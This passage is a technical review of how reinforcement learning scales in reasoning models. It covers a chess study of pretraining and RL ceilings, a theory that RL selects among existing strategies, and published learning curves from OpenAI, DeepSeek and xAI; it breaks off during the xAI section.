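Most of the runs described so far started from models that another developer had pretrained on large amounts of text, so researchers could test how the RL recipe affected the plateau but not how pretraining did. Shen and colleagues controlled both in a July 2026 study of chess. Small models can learn to play chess tolerably well, records of human games are plentiful, and a program can check every move. If pretraining fixes a ceiling, models of the same size with different amounts of pretraining should level off at different heights under the same RL.

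### From human games to puzzles

The team pretrained models of ten sizes on games played in 2022 on Lichess, a free chess website, by people rated from about 800 (a beginner) to 3000 (among the strongest players). The team wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. The models learned to predict the next token from between 200 million and about 52 billion tokens of these games.

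Fine-tuning then taught the models to consider several lines of play before moving. It used 33,000 puzzles, each with one best line of play. For every puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed eight first moves and played out about eight continuations of each, usually about five moves long. The team merged these into a tree and wrote out its branches one after another as a reasoning trace containing only chess moves. The final answer was the continuation that a verifier, such as the chess engine Stockfish, rated best. Fine-tuning on answers alone also raised pass@1, but it added little to pass@16 in the larger models, so the team used traces throughout.

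RL used GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, 70% of them from the two easiest of five difficulty bands. The model played a move, received the opponent's reply and played again. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Each step covered 256 puzzles with 8 rollouts each, so a run of 5,000 steps went through the puzzle set about 20 times. The main experiment had 36 combinations of pretraining and RL across models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Models of each size received several amounts of pretraining, followed by 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL.

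The test set contains another 1,480 puzzles. Average scores exclude the 320 hardest, which the models rarely solved. To keep the test fair, the team deleted every pretraining game that reached the starting position of any puzzle.

### Better single attempts, little change in sixteen

RL raised pass@1 substantially in every run, and more RL raised it further. In the 20-million-parameter models, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL and then more slowly. In the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, and more pretraining often improved it more than spending the same compute on RL.

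The scores before RL show how much room each model had to improve. They come from *Chess-SFT-Models*, the page where pavelslab-nyu released its fine-tuned models.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.53 billion | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| 50 million | 0.23 billion | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| 50 million | 41 billion | 21.7% | 68.3% |
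| 200 million | 0.27 billion | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| 200 million | 53 billion | 36.5% | 81.0% |
| 680 million | 0.08 billion | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| 680 million | 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

The last model could nearly double its pass@1 without solving any puzzle it did not already solve within 16 attempts. The reweighting account therefore predicts a rising pass@1 with a flat pass@16, and Shen and colleagues note that this pattern agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. Sixteen is a modest number of attempts, though.

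The models that gained least in pass@16 also appear to have trained for fewer steps. Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*, which contains the checkpoints saved during RL, has no run longer than 2,000 steps for models of 50 million parameters or more, while eight of the ten runs with the smallest models went on to about 5,000. The release lacks some of the larger models' runs.

Part of the smallest models' early gain in pass@16 may have come from RL repairing a fault in how they handled longer sequences. Pretraining used sequences of up to 1,024 tokens and fine-tuning up to 3,072, but the intended adjustment for the longer positions was missing. Restoring it improved the scores after fine-tuning, particularly for the smaller models. Shen and colleagues suggest that the 20-million-parameter model also gained by learning to consider more distinct first moves.

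### A straight line cut from a sigmoid

Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to their learning curves and read the ceiling from it. Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line:

R(C) = R_ref + slope · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R is pass@1 after C FLOPs of RL, and R_ref is the fitted score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

The line is a first-order approximation to the sigmoid, meaning that it matches the curve's height and slope at one point and ignores the bend. Let s be the share of the total gain that a run has made, B the sigmoid's steepness, R₀ the score before RL and A the asymptote. Differentiating the sigmoid with respect to log₁₀ C gives

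slope = B · ln 10 · (A − R₀) · s · (1 − s)

Halfway through its gain, a hypothetical run with B = 1.7 and a total gain of 30 points climbs at a rate of 29 points per tenfold increase in compute. The rate is 11 points at 10% or 90% of the gain, and about 2 at 2% or 98%. A shallow slope can therefore mean that a run has made almost none of its gain or almost all of it. Both cases occurred in the chess runs. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models quickly came close to saturation and had low slopes, so the team based the law on the third and fourth difficulty bands.

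The same sigmoid can't give a reliable estimate of a run's ceiling until the run saturates, because early on, a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces almost the same curve as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. The next table compares two invented sigmoids with B = 1.7.

| RL compute (arbitrary units) | Total gain of 30 points, midpoint at 10,000 | Total gain of 60 points, midpoint at 15,000 |
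|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +1.8 points | +1.9 points |
| 5,000 | +7.1 | +8.0 |
| 10,000 | +15.0 | +20.1 |
| 100,000 | +29.4 | +57.7 |

Up to 5,000 units, the two curves stay within a point of each other, even though one ceiling is twice as far above the starting score as the other. Measurement noise could easily hide a gap that small. Only the 20-million-parameter runs reached the part of the curve where gains level off. The larger models would need roughly ten times as much RL compute per run to reach it.

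Shen and colleagues write that nobody should take their straight line as evidence that RL improvement is unbounded.

### What pretraining loss predicts

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the moves in human games that it has not seen. It involves no puzzles and no reasoning traces, yet it predicts the results of RL remarkably well. Across the 36 runs, the rank correlation between loss and the fitted score after RL was 0.93 at a reference compute of 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 0.99 at 10²⁰. (The sign is negative, since a lower loss goes with a higher score.) The published fits for the third and fourth difficulty bands give these scores:

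| Pretraining loss | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

A small improvement in predicting human moves corresponds to a large improvement in solving puzzles, and RL widens the percentage-point gap between strong and weak starting models. The team estimates that no amount of data or parameters would bring the move-prediction loss below about 0.41, because human moves are partly unpredictable. At that loss, the fitted formula implies a pass@1 limit of about 68% at 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL.

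The values in the right-hand column are extrapolated, and many of the runs ended well short of 10²⁰ FLOPs. By the team's way of counting compute, 5,000 steps with a 20-million-parameter model used at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, even if every rollout filled the length limit. For the small models, 10²⁰ FLOPs is more than ten times the compute used in training, and those are the models whose curves had started to bend. The correlation of 0.99 is therefore partly between loss and extrapolated values.

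Pretraining also affects how quickly RL raises the score. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute has a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. That gain grows by 1.6 to 1.9 points with ten times as many pretraining tokens, and by 0.4 to 1.4 points with ten times as many parameters.

To test the law, the team left out one run at a time, refitted on the other 35 and predicted the missing one. The typical error was 1 point with the measured pretraining loss and 2 points with a loss estimated from model size and token count. When they left out every 680-million-parameter run, the error for that size rose to almost 5 points. This last error is the best guide to how accurate the law would be for larger models.

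These errors are small, but some of the runs also changed very little. With an estimated loss, the median R² for a single run was −0.86, which means that for a typical run, a constant equal to the run's average would have fit better than the prediction. With the measured loss, the median rose to 0.65. Shen and colleagues reply, correctly, that R² is unstable when a curve hardly changes. Still, the law predicts a learning curve's overall level better than it predicts how the curve rises.

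The most direct evidence on a ceiling comes from the ten runs with 20-million-parameter models, where the team could fit the full sigmoid. The asymptotes, the levels that RL seemed to be heading for, ranged from 12% to 47%, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation between them. The models had the same size, fine-tuning and RL recipe, and differed only in the amount of pretraining, which ranged from 0.53 to 53 billion tokens. Khatri and colleagues had moved the asymptote of a fixed model by changing the RL recipe, and these runs show that it also depends on the model's pretraining.

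This fits a ceiling set by pretraining, and the scores before RL add support. Before RL, the same ten models solved between 21% and 50% of puzzles within 16 attempts. If the least pretrained model has the lowest asymptote and the most pretrained has the highest, as the fit suggests, unlimited RL would raise each model's single-attempt score no higher than its initial 16-attempt score. The comparison is rough because the released table and the paper label their test sets differently. But the results can be explained without RL having passed the starting models' sampling ceilings, which would be higher still with more attempts.

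The same correlation could also appear if RL builds new abilities, because a model that has seen more games tracks the board better and has better skills for RL to combine. The weak models also had a disadvantage unrelated to ability. If all puzzles were equally hard, a model with a pass@1 of 3.0% would get no correct answer, and so no learning signal, in 78% of its groups of eight rollouts, compared with 41% for a model at 10.6%. Larger groups might have raised the lowest asymptotes, but the study did not vary group size.

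*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar limit in general language models trained on chess with RL, which plateaued far below expert level. It attributes this to the models' poor internal understanding of chess, which it says RL alone may not fully overcome.

The law can also be used to divide compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. Along the fitted law's predicted frontier, that share grows from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Starting RL early from a weakly pretrained model was not worthwhile, because the extra RL could not make up for the weaker start.

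### Which moves RL strengthens

Each chess position has a short list of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could measure how RL changed the probability of every move. This is harder in ordinary text, where it is difficult to define one step of reasoning or list the alternatives to it. For each puzzle, they sampled 128 reasoning traces, computed the probability of each legal move after every trace, and averaged across traces. They analyzed one model, with 50 million parameters and 4.6 billion tokens of pretraining, over its first 750 steps of RL.

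The first test was of the simplest version of reweighting, the one behind Karan and Du's power sampling, in which RL raises every probability to the same power and rescales. After 750 steps the best single exponent was 1.35, so on average RL did sharpen the model's preferences. But applying that exponent to the fine-tuned model closed only 17% of the gap between its move probabilities and those of the RL-trained model. Letting each position have its own exponent closed 49% of the gap in the median position, and from 8% to 93% across the middle half of positions. This rules out uniform sharpening but is still consistent with reweighting, because rewards can also raise the probability of a move that the model ranked fourth.

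The team then sorted positions by what happened to the correct move. Three of the categories matter here:

- In ground-truth amplification, the correct move was already among the model's top three, stayed there and gained probability.
- In tail discovery, the correct move started outside the top three with a probability below 5% and ended inside the top three.
- In wrong-mode amplification, the correct move ended outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model had initially liked best gained probability.

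On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified the correct move. Tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification both became more common as the puzzles got harder. In one puzzle from the hardest band, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves but left little on the correct one. During RL, the correct move became the most likely, but a different wrong move kept a significant share of the probability.

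RL can make a wrong move more likely in a test position, even though training never rewards wrong moves, because it affects test positions only through general habits. Most of the training puzzles were easy, and the model's most likely move on an easy puzzle is often right, so RL probably taught the model to give that move even more probability. On a hard puzzle, this habit makes the wrong move more likely.

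Wrong-mode amplification also helps explain how pass@16 can stay flat while pass@1 rises. If the probability of the correct move in a one-move puzzle falls from 4% to 1%, pass@1 on that puzzle drops 3 points but pass@16 drops 33, which can cancel the gains on other puzzles.

Gains also depended on puzzle difficulty in a much larger model. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces from a stronger one and then applied RL. Scores rose consistently on beginner and intermediate puzzles, but on expert puzzles they rose less or fell. The paper attributes this to less reliable reasoning on complex positions, which gives RL less to learn from.

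### Nearly absent and new

Tail discovery is the study's strongest evidence for something beyond sharpening, but how much it shows depends on the 5% threshold, which is generous. The team estimates that eight moves are about a third of the legal moves in a position, so a typical position has around 24. Random play would choose each one about 4% of the time, so a move that the model gave no more than a chance probability counts as part of the tail.

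A move with a 4% probability has a 28% chance of appearing in a group of eight rollouts, and RL can then reward it in the ordinary way. A move can also rank in the top three with very little probability. If a model puts 95% of its probability on one move, the third-ranked move has at most 2.5%. The category of discovered moves may therefore combine some that became much more likely with others that became only slightly more likely.

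To solve a whole puzzle, a model must get every move right, so the probabilities of the moves multiply. A model with a 4% chance of finding each of three moves solves the puzzle about once in 16,000 attempts. If each chance rises to 60%, it solves the puzzle 22% of the time. The chess data are not enough to determine whether such a gain counts as a new ability.

During reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning traces grew broader, with more alternatives at each point, while their maximum depth stayed about the same or fell slightly. This suggests that the model did not learn to calculate further ahead. It became more likely to mention the correct move and to choose the best of the moves it had considered, but it still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's rollouts contained a solution's first four moves.

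The replies the model imagined for its opponent also improved, though less than its own moves did. The reward checks only the model's own moves. One explanation is better chess judgement. Another is that the model shifted towards imitating stronger players. Its pretraining games came from players of all levels, from beginners to masters, and both sides make better moves in a stronger player's games. This shift would be a literal form of persona selection and would not require deeper calculation. The corpus allows a model to be pretrained only on strong players' games, and comparing that model with the RL-trained one would show how much of the gain such a shift could explain.

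The traces may not faithfully record how the model chooses, either. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, another chess study, also finds that RL shifted the whole distribution of move quality upwards. But when fine-tuning had taught the model to predict the best move directly, RL led to reasoning that was inconsistent with the move it played. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves, which is closer to what Shen and colleagues did, kept the reasoning consistent and gave comparable results.

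### The mathematics check and the limits of chess

To test whether the pattern holds for language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of it mathematical web text. They saved it at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each version on worked solutions, and ran up to 3,000 steps of GRPO on 24,900 problems from GSM8K, MATH and DeepScaleR. As with the chess models, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL on 500 held-out problems, and pretraining loss predicted scores more closely as RL compute increased. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute again grew almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

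The mathematics experiment is a real replication of the scaling result, since its data, architecture and form of reasoning all differed from those in the chess study. It is narrower, though, because all 14 versions of the model come from one pretraining run at one size. The team also reported only pass@1, so they did not test whether RL leaves pass@16 flat in mathematics, and they had no equivalent of the move-by-move analysis.

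Shen and colleagues warn against applying their chess numbers to language models. Their vocabulary has 81 tokens, verification is exact, the largest model has 1 billion parameters, and reasoning about a position needs no knowledge of the world. The short list of legal moves probably matters most for the question of a ceiling. With about 24 moves to choose from, a group of eight rollouts has a fair chance of including the right one even if the model has no preference for it. A language model has far more tokens to choose from, so tail discovery should be harder in open-ended text than in chess, and RL should depend more on pretraining.

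## A theory in which selection produces the observed scaling laws

Researchers adopted the sigmoid and the log-linear law because both fitted their data. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, derived both laws from a theory in which RL mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. If the derivation is sound, this account predicts curves of either shape.

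### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

The theory builds on the two-stage model of Chen and colleagues (final version published as *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, ICLR 2026), in which RL moves a language model towards its most successful reasoning pattern. The speed of this shift depends on the starting model. If its overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, the combined share of the other patterns shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is training time. A weaker starting model may first stall on its second-best pattern.

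The ICLR version adds that RL mainly changes a small set of critical tokens, which steer the model towards one pattern or another. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found similar evidence using a hybrid of Qwen3-4B before and after RL, in which the trained model replaced only a few of the starting model's choices. The hybrid solved 19.0% of problems in one attempt, compared with 19.8% for the fully trained model.

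Cheng and colleagues keep the two stages but let the model get better at carrying out strategies on its training problems. Each problem has some valid strategies, meaning ones that can lead to a right answer. If a valid strategy succeeds at rate R before training, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, its final success rate on that problem is

R / (R + (1 − R) · e^(−1/β))

With β = 0.1, a strategy that worked 1% of the time before RL works 99.6% of the time afterwards. All valid strategies become almost equally reliable, so the reward no longer favours one over another, and the KL term keeps them in their original proportions. Suppose a model guesses 50% of the time, uses algebra 40% of the time and lists cases 10% of the time, and only guessing is invalid. After RL with a very weak KL penalty, it stops guessing and uses algebra 80% of the time and lists cases 20% of the time, the same four-to-one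 ratio as before.

This result holds only with some KL penalty, however small. Without one, the theory predicts that the model settles on whichever valid strategies it used most at the start. The published experiments don't test the result directly. Doing so would require comparing how often the model uses each surviving strategy before and after RL.

How far these preferences carry over to a new problem depends on feature overlap, the theory's measure of how similarly the model represents two problems. If the overlap is 0.5 and training has multiplied the odds of algebra over guessing by 100 on a training problem, it multiplies those odds on the new problem by 100^0.5, or 10. In the long run, the model uses only the strategies with the most support across the training set, weighted by their overlap with the new problem, even if that problem needs a different one.

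Transfer varied a great deal in the experiments. After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B rose from 54.3% to 66.1% on ACPBench, a set of planning questions, while Gemma-3-12B fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. The theory allows both outcomes because the two models start with different preferences. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps, so the opposite result would have fit the theory equally well.

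### From selection to the two laws

For the scaling laws, Cheng and colleagues simplify the theory to a single training problem. Let u be the probability that the model picks a valid strategy for it. They assume that, from some point in training, the model carries out every valid strategy equally well and improves no further, so the pass rate on the problem depends only on u. With a negligible KL penalty, the policy gradient then gives

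du/dt = κ · u²(1 − u)²

This is the growth law of the earlier two-mode example. The number of strategies affects only the constant κ, which sets the speed. Solving the equation gives the training time needed to get from a starting probability p to any later value u:

κt = H(u) − H(p), where H(u) = 1/(1 − u) − 1/u + 2 ln(u/(1 − u))

On each test problem, the log-odds of using the favoured strategies rise in step with those on the training problem, scaled by the overlap. The average test score therefore climbs from the model's pass rate with the other strategies towards its pass rate with the favoured ones. The pass rate with the favoured strategies is the asymptote A in the sigmoid that Cheng and colleagues derive. It is a best-mode ceiling, and under their assumptions the starting model's skill at carrying out those strategies determines it.

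A sigmoid and a straight line both closely approximate the exact curve over a limited range. The next table shows an invented model that starts with a 10% chance of choosing a valid strategy and carries out valid strategies perfectly, with κ = 1. The sigmoid and the line both match the exact curve at 30% and 60%, and the sigmoid runs from 0% to 100%.

| Training time | Exact curve | Log-linear law | Sigmoid |
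|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 11.6 | 40% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| 13.3 | 50% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| 14.9 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 19.8 | 80% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| 26.6 | 90% | 100% | 88.8% |
| 38.1 | 95% | 125% | 95.8% |

Between 30% and 60%, the straight line and the sigmoid differ by about half a point, which is too little to tell them apart in noisy data. Later, the straight line passes 100%, while the sigmoid stays close to the exact curve.

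Cheng and colleagues prove that the error of either law shrinks with the square of the range of u it covers. In the main text, they put the error bounds below 1% for ranges of up to 30 points. In the appendix, they give much larger bounds for one such range, from 65% to 95%, at 4.90 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the log-linear law. By their formulas, the test score rises by only about 5 points in that case, so the sigmoid's bound is almost as large as the gain. The real errors can be much smaller than these upper limits, as they are in the table.

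The range is also narrow in compute. In the plotted cases, a 30-point rise in u takes at most about 2.4 times the compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues fitted their sigmoid over a 33-fold range. Selection can produce a log-linear rise over a range that wide if problems start with very different chances of success, as in the earlier example with many problems, but the theorem does not cover that case.

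The proofs depend on several other simplifications:

- The model's representation of each problem stays fixed during training, and training can only adjust how the model uses it.
- At the start, the model is equally likely to use any valid strategy for the training problem, and equally likely to use any invalid one.
- Training uses the exact average reward, so even a strategy that would never appear in 16 rollouts receives its share of the update. A plateau from lost exploration can't occur.
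- The model never gets better at carrying out a strategy on the test problems.

The last of these looks the least realistic. *Select and Improve* (2026) examined it by fine-tuning models, before RL, to reason forward, backward or in either direction. The test had evaluation problems, which suit forward reasoning, and inversion problems, which suit backward reasoning. RL made backward reasoning substantially more accurate on inversion problems but did not improve it on evaluation problems. The best-mode ceiling can therefore rise during training. The same experiments also support selection. The model taught both directions did better because it had more strategies to choose from, and it did not learn a new one during RL.

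### Two runs extended from 200 to 350 steps

Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to two GRPO runs that started from Qwen3-14B-Base. One trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. They tracked scores on MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and ACPBench.

Both laws fit the first 200 steps with an R² above 0.99 "on average". That must refer to the curve averaged over the five benchmarks, because the R² values for single benchmarks ranged from 0.845 to 0.987. On each benchmark, the R² of the two laws differed by less than 0.04.

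They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute, and compared the new scores with the forecasts. The mathematics-only run followed the log-linear law more closely. In the run with programming problems, scores began to level off, and the sigmoid better forecast its average score and its scores on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench. Forecasts were generally less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

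Doubling the first run's compute would only weakly test whether its scores follow the log-linear law or the sigmoid. Its published coefficients for AIME 2024 imply that going from about 4,200 GPU-hours, near the end of the fitted range, to 8,400 would add 3.9 points under the log-linear law and 1.4 under the sigmoid. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, with 32 answers sampled for each, so sampling noise alone has a standard error of up to 1.5 points. For the run with programming problems, the same doubling implies gains of 6.6 points under the log-linear law and 1.5 under the sigmoid, a difference that is easier to detect. That run had also been improving faster on all five benchmarks, so it may have got further along the same kind of curve.

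The fitted asymptotes are poor evidence about the starting model's limit. For the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, the sigmoid levels off at 36.1%, but the run with programming problems reached 46.2% by step 200 from the same starting model, with a fitted asymptote of 46.6%. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on 40,000 solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, it scored 63.0%. Because the solutions came from another model, this result doesn't show what more RL would achieve, but it does rule out 46.6% as the limit for a model of this size. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics-only fit put the asymptote at 100% and the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, which means only that the curve had not yet started to level off.

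### How pass@1024 can rise without new strategies

Cheng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem before and after RL. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | pass@1 before RL | After mathematics | After mathematics and programming | pass@1024 before RL | After mathematics | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
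| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA | 36.7% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

pass@1 rose on every benchmark, while pass@1024 often fell, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. BoxNet is the clearest exception. After training on mathematics alone, the share of BoxNet problems that the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34.0% to 51.0%.

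Amplifying rare strategies can raise pass@1024 in a way that looks like a new ability. Suppose the starting model picks a valid strategy for a problem once in 4,096 attempts and always carries it out correctly. It has a 22% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the strategy 12 times as common, that chance rises to 95%, although a single attempt still succeeds only 0.3% of the time. On a benchmark with many such problems, pass@1024 can therefore rise a lot while pass@1 barely moves. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for k attempts, in which the outcome depends on problems with success rates near 1/k.

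On BoxNet, Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, even though the number of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 16 to 30 out of 100. Pass@1 fell because Gemma gave 2,819 fewer correct answers to the 16 problems it could already solve and only 1,011 correct answers to the 14 new ones.

The theory also attributes losses to selection, which can make a successful method less likely. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs were too slow, apparently because the model had stopped choosing the fast method. Of the 377 CodeContests problems, the trained model could no longer solve 22 that the starting model could,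 and it solved 12 that the starting model could not.

Some of the other changes are much less certain. The fall on AIME 2024 after training on mathematics came from two problems, one that the starting model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another that it had solved once. Changes that small could easily be chance.

### Strategies absent from 16 samples

To check whether RL changes which strategies a model chooses in practice, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from Qwen3-14B before RL with 16 after the mathematics-only run, on each of 240 questions from six benchmarks. The language model GPT-5.6-Luna described the main strategy of each answer, then grouped the descriptions for each question without being told which model had written the answer or whether it was correct. A second model checked the labels. Two answers counted as using the same strategy if they differed only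 in notation, wording or calculation errors.

The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A theory of selection predicts this narrowing, and other researchers have found it with different models. *DyJR* (2026) counted 2.6 strategies per problem for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.3 after GRPO, on 50 problems with 16 answers each. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that every RL method tested, including those designed to preserve variety, left the model with fewer strategies than it started with, and that the number kept falling with longer training.

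One finding from the same comparison seems to contradict the theory. Of the 3,840 answers after RL, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. On one LiveCodeBench question about finding patterns in text, all of the starting model's 16 answers compared every pair of matching positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search.

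Sixteen answers are too few to show that the model lacked a strategy. A strategy it uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance (0.95^16) of not appearing in 16 answers, and even one it uses 17% of the time would be absent from about one batch in 20. The starting model used binary search in 8 of its 16 answers to another LiveCodeBench question, so it knew the technique.

Some strategies would appear new even without any training. Suppose a model uses four strategies on a question, with shares of 75%, 15%, 5% and 5%. A batch of 16 answers would contain about three of them on average, close to the 3.24 that Cheng and colleagues observed. In a second batch from the same model, about 5.5% of answers would use a strategy absent from the first. On this rough estimate, chance could account for a little under half of the 12.7%. The rest suggests that RL changed which strategies the model used, either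 by making rare ones common or by creating new ones.

Cheng and colleagues could separate these possibilities with data they already have, because they sampled 1,024 answers from the starting model on five of the six benchmarks. A strategy with a 5% share would almost certainly appear at least once in 1,024 answers, and one with a 0.3% share would appear about 95% of the time. Classifying those answers would show how many of the strategies were rare before RL. The binary search example comes from LiveCodeBench, which would need new samples.

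### A library that may not be fixed

The derivation strengthens the earlier point that the shape of a learning curve can't refute the reweighting account, because it covers the two laws that researchers fit. The curves don't show that selection produced them either, since Ghosh and colleagues derive a similar S-shaped curve from a theory that contains no strategies.

Cheng and colleagues assume that a model starts with a finite library of strategies and that training only changes the probability of each one. Their equations have no way to add a strategy, so a good fit to the data can't count as evidence that RL never adds one.

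*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the library can grow. The study pretrained a small model on chains of simple symbol replacements, then applied RL that rewarded only the final answer. RL first made the single replacements more reliable. The model then began to combine several replacements into one step and reused these shortcuts on later problems. It solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Whether such shortcuts emerged depended on how pretraining had organised the simple steps.

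The study found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on a task that involved simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model needed no more than 16 attempts to produce valid shortened solutions that its starting version rarely produced within 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that the model had never been required to solve in training.

A defender of the fixed library could reply that it contained every possible shortcut from the start, each with a tiny probability. Under the theory, though, a strategy's waiting time is roughly the inverse of its starting probability. A shortcut made of three steps, each with a 1% chance, starts at one in a million and would need about a million units of training. If easier problems reward the three steps separately, each would become common after about 100 units, and the shortcut could follow soon afterwards. The symbol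 experiment fits this second route, since single steps appeared first and shortcuts later. RL would still be reweighting single steps, but the theory would have to describe selection among steps, and its library of complete strategies would no longer predict when a new strategy appears.

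## What the frontier laboratories have shown

Cheng and colleagues extended their longest runs to 350 steps. Frontier laboratories have used far more RL compute on much larger models, and several have published learning curves. These curves cover a wider range of compute than the academic runs, but most come with few details about the training.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. It plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against training compute and, separately, against the compute o1 uses to think when it answers. In both plots, accuracy rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute. A later version with relative units shows that each plot covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

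When it released o3 seven months later, OpenAI (2025) reported "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and thinking, with clear gains from each. A plot from the launch video shows o1 and o3 on one line, which rises from about 26% to 88% on AIME as compute grows 10,000-fold. o1 covers the first three tenfold increases and o3 covers the last. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, infers in *How far can reasoning models scale* that the axis counts only RL compute, because a model with one ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute could hardly have scored 25% on AIME.

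A steady rise over four tenfold increases is evidence against a low ceiling for o1, whose pretrained model presumably stayed the same throughout its run. The last increase is weaker evidence because OpenAI did not say whether o3 started from the same pretrained model. AIME also could not show whether the gains would have continued, because at about 15 points per tenfold increase, one more increase would take a score of 88% past 100%.

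### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the fullest account, including the starting model. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, and was trained for 10,400 steps of GRPO, with 16 sampled answers to each of 32 questions per step. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%.

The R1-Zero run used 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours, or about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI had estimated about 20% for R1, assuming that RL generated about 2 trillion tokens. Under DeepSeek's settings, the R1-Zero run could not have generated that many. It would have produced only about 0.21 trillion even if every rollout had reached the length limit.

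The 10,400 steps covered the training questions 1.6 times, so each question received about 26 rollouts on average. As in the run by Cheng and colleagues, that is too few to find rare solutions to particular questions, so RL must have worked mainly by strengthening general habits.

Checking one's own work is one candidate for a new ability gained in training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model develops new forms of reflection at particular stages. On the reweighting account, training made a rare habit of the pretrained model common. The timing also complicates DeepSeek's interpretation, because the developers doubled the length limit from about 33,000 to 66,000 tokens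 at step 8,200. Scores and answer lengths both jumped then, and a model with more room can reconsider its work more often.

The jump resembles the higher asymptote that Khatri and colleagues got from longer rollouts. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps would not have predicted it. The run ended 2,200 steps after that point, so it shows little about where the new recipe would have levelled off.

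### Grok 4 and Muse Spark

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs "at pretraining scale", with smooth gains over more than ten times as much compute as any earlier run. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the company's figure as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, the previous model. xAI's plot has compute on the horizontal axis and pass@1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, on the vertical. It also marks gains from tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter, and from extra compute at answering time. The highest scores on the plot therefore do not come from RL compute alone.

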